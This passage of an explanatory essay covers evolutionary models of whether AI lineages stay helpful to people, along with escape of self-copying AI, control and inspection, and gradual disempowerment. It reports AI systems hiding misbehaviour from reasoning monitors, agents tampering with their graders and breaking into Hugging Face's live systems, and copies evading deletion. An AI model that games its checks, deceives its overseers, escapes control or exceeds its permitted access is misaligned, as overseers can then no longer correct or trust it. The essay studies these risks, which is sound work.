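Helping people works like insurance for a lineage, because people repair the copies that help them. The term p/c is larger when shocks are common and helping takes little from the lineage. The next term subtracts the value of repairs that people give to unhelpful copies by mistake, since a lineage gets those without helping. The last term subtracts the repairs the lineage can make alone.

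Suppose that shocks hit in 2 per cent of generations (p = 0.02), helping uses 5 per cent of a copy's resources (c = 0.05) and people are right nine times out of ten (s = 0.9, so r = 0.8). If the lineage cannot repair itself, selection favours copies that help about 28 per cent of the time. If it can do a tenth as much repair as people (h = 0.1), the figure falls to about 16 per cent. If h is above about 0.23, selection favours copies that never help, even though people still provide most of the repair.

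People's accuracy matters just as much. Even if the lineage cannot repair itself, selection favours taking no help from people who are less than about 78 per cent accurate. Perfect accuracy would raise the share only to 40 per cent.

Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make AI helpful. If helping makes people richer, and richer people build more data centres, rival lineages that did nothing to help gain just as much. Selection favours help only when people's support goes mainly to the systems that helped them, as when soybeans cut off bacteria that supply no nitrogen. The Noema essay's argument from foresight has a similar gap. Each of several competing AIs could see that it needed people and still prefer to let the others look after them. A single dominant AI would have more reason to look after people, because it would bear the whole loss if it didn't.

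The result changes if people also reward helpful systems in ordinary times. In the example, if each copy that people supported received about 6 per cent more resources, this would offset what it lost by helping, and selection would always favour helping. Customers already pay for AI that is useful to them, so this condition may be easy to meet for some kinds of help. But they might also pay for a system that benefits them by deceiving or harming somebody else.

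### How the need could fade

A lineage could spend resources on its own repair instead of on helping people. In the example, helping takes 5 per cent of a copy's resources and secures 0.8 of the repair that people provide. As soon as the same 5 per cent would provide more repair than that if spent on self-repair, selection switches completely to self-repair and help drops to zero. Lo and Zhao found no gradual decline in this case, so people might get little warning.

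AI's need for people could also fade even if technology doesn't improve. If people can repair only a fixed number of copies, a growing AI population gets less human repair per copy. A lineage with an h of 0.1 would pass the limit of 0.23 after growing to about 2.3 times its original size. This applies to technicians replacing chips, but not to a software fix, which can serve every copy at once.

People might also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits when someone else does it. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, which would take many generations. A government can tax everyone to pay inspectors, so the problem is easier to solve than the model suggests, as long as the inspectors can keep up with the AI systems.

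### When some help is too little

Selection might favour some helpful behaviour but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that each helpful copy raises the growth rate of the human population, each unhelpful one lowers it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. If there is no limit to AI's influence, the share of helpful behaviour has to exceed

harm / (benefit + harm)

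where the harm is the effect of unhelpful behaviour and the benefit is the effect of helpful behaviour. If the benefit is three times the harm, people need a share of at least 25 per cent. In the example, the 16 per cent that selection favours at an h of 0.1 is too little, and the human population eventually falls to zero if AI can keep growing without human repair. That takes surprisingly little self-repair. A lineage that could rebuild only a tenth of its copies after each shock would still grow in the long run if it grew by more than about 5 per cent in each ordinary generation.

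In the model, an AI that cannot repair itself at all is much less dangerous. As the number of people falls, they do fewer repairs, shocks reduce the AI population, and people recover. *Didinium* was similarly dependent on its prey in Gause's tubes, and starved when the prey ran out. The model therefore gives Butler's argument some support when dependence is complete. But populations in the model can shrink to any fraction without dying out, whereas chance events could wipe out a real human population that fell far enough.

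Between these cases, the outcome can depend on chance. When Lo and Zhao let people's capacity for repair grow with their numbers, helpfulness and human population growth reinforced each other. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations run from the same starting point, help reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Frequent early shocks favoured people because they slowed the growth of AI while human numbers were still rising.

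### How far to trust the model

Nobody has measured the quantities in these equations. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Assuming no self-repair and no ordinary rewards, selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them. With rewards worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal output, the figure rose to 36.4 per cent. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

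The model also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, so that some help while others do not. If all the copies in the worked example acted together, selection would favour no help instead of 28 per cent. Copies of one AI model share their training, so some coordination seems likely.

The link between AI's help and human population growth is another weak point. Birth rates have usually fallen as countries became richer and healthier, so useful AI might not increase the human population. The model's broader point, that AI could keep doing people some good while doing them more harm than good overall, does not depend on that link.

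The speed of selection is also a problem. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, selection typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to bring behaviour close to the favoured level, or 12 to 45 human generations if there are 50 AI generations to each human one. A company can change its model's behaviour in a single round of training, so developers' decisions could easily matter more than selection among lineages.

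### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks thinks developers' decisions will not override selection, because competition will shape those decisions. He imagines some companies telling their AI agents not to break the law, and less scrupulous ones telling theirs only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so its owners gain an advantage. On this view, it would not be enough for some developers to build considerate AI, since others would outcompete them.

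Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that this confuses two kinds of selection. Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection, which requires only that things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they reproduce. Dog breeding also meets that definition, yet it has often produced meek and obedient animals, because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating. They argue that AI is domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which models to copy and which to withdraw. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but they see no good reason to expect selfishness when people choose.

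Competition does not have to make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. That works when the customer is the one at risk. A company that buys an AI agent to outwit its rivals may not mind if the agent also deceives other people, just as some breeders want vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI need not be safe. On their argument, the danger depends on what buyers, governments and armies choose rather than on what evolution favours, and those choices were Hendrycks's main worry.

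They also leave aside another reason to expect selfish behaviour. An AI with almost any goal can pursue it better if it keeps running and has more resources, whether or not selection has shaped it. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, likewise stresses that evolution built people to reproduce while engineers build AI, and criticises expecting AI to behave like a living thing. If that is right, AI may lack an animal's drive to dominate but would also lack any evolved reason to care for others.

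### Copies that escape

Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it began to reproduce without human control, as domestic animals do when they go feral, but they disagree about how close that is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of their institutions, adds that AI could evolve much faster than animals because it could pass on improvements acquired during use and even design new ones. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that uncontrolled evolution is further off than *Evolvable AI* suggests.

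In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines and copied themselves there. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could allow evolution to begin.

Making a copy is easier than keeping it running. If each escaped copy makes n more copies per month and defenders find and delete a fraction q of them, the escaped population grows only when n(1 − q) is greater than 1. If defenders catch 99 per cent, each copy has to make more than 100 others a month for the population to grow, each on a computer whose owner fails to notice. Defenders could therefore stop an outbreak without catching every copy.

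But TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that Müller and his co-authors also worry that any imperfect control will favour the copies best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a variant cut its chance of deletion from 99 per cent to about 50, it would need to make only a little over two copies a month to keep spreading. Defenders would have to eliminate escaped copies before such a variant appeared. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable warning levels. An obvious measure to track would be the average number of surviving copies that each escaped copy leaves.

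### What designers can do that evolution cannot

Evolution can only build on what has already succeeded, but designers can prepare for a danger that has never occurred, test a system before releasing it, and go back to an earlier version if the new one behaves badly. They can also check that every copy is identical, so that selection has no variation to act on. Most importantly, they can try to make an AI that helps people even when it gains nothing by helping. If they succeeded, people's safety would no longer depend on AI needing them.

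It is hard to know whether they have succeeded. Engineers understand how an aircraft works, but they cannot yet read most of what a neural network has learned, so they rely heavily on watching how it behaves. Müller and colleagues argue that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. If people then used the system a billion times a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same in use as in tests, but a deceptive system would not.

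Recent evidence gives reason to doubt that assumption. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation with roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents depended on people for computers and electricity, but that did not prevent any of this behaviour.

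Such cases show that training can reward the appearance of good behaviour, though they do not show how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use, where it usually does roughly what people ask. Lo and Zhao's model includes the possibility of faking. In one example, honest help reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent, and inspectors make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Honest help is the best choice only if the penalty for failing inspection is between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. A weaker penalty is too small to be worth avoiding, while a harsher one makes faking the best choice because honest systems lose so much when inspectors misjudge them. Better inspection would therefore do more good than harsher punishment.

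In the simulations in Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (2026), too little or too much control can also lead to bad outcomes, while moderate control leads to stable cooperation. But Chakraborty's equations assume that control is stabilising, so the simulations are weak evidence that real institutions would have that effect.

Good behaviour that depends on control may also disappear when control ends. Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent and people stop favouring the systems that help. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the size of fully helpful lineages relative to purely selfish ones would have fallen by more than 90 per cent.

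### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if AI never escapes or attacks anyone. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do without most people's cooperation and have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, because a company that refuses to automate may lose business to one that does.

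This dependence differs from the kind Butler described. AI might still need chip engineers and electricians long after governments had stopped needing most people's taxes. Its reliance on a few skilled workers would protect everyone else only if those workers were able and willing to bargain for them.

People may also give up the skills they would need to take back control. In a separate calculation by Lo and Zhao, people either rely on AI or give up some reproductive success to keep abilities that work without it. The share who keep those abilities equals the chance that AI fails during a human generation, divided by the fraction of reproductive success they give up. If the chance is 10 per cent and they give up 30 per cent of their reproductive success, a third of people keep the abilities. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 3 per cent, only a tenth do.

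Growing dependence on both sides could also lead to a merger. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that people and AI might come to function as one evolutionary individual. They compare this to the merger that produced complex cells, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* Selection would then act on the combination, which could give both partners a strong interest in each other's survival. But mitochondria reproduce together with their cells, whereas an AI company can copy its models whether or not its customers have children. Even a successful merger could leave people, like mitochondria, unable to live alone. Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome depends on how societies govern AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*.

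Pensioners are a partial counterexample to Kulveit's argument. Most no longer work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in many democracies, because they vote and because other people care about them and expect to grow old. Legal rights can outlast the economic need that helped create them. Norway is also an encouraging case. Oil revenue makes a government less dependent on its taxpayers, and in several countries it has helped rulers ignore them. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund for the whole population. Timing also matters in Lo and Zhao's model. If people begin to reward helpful AI only after they have lost control over its copying, helpful lineages may by then be rare and slow to recover.
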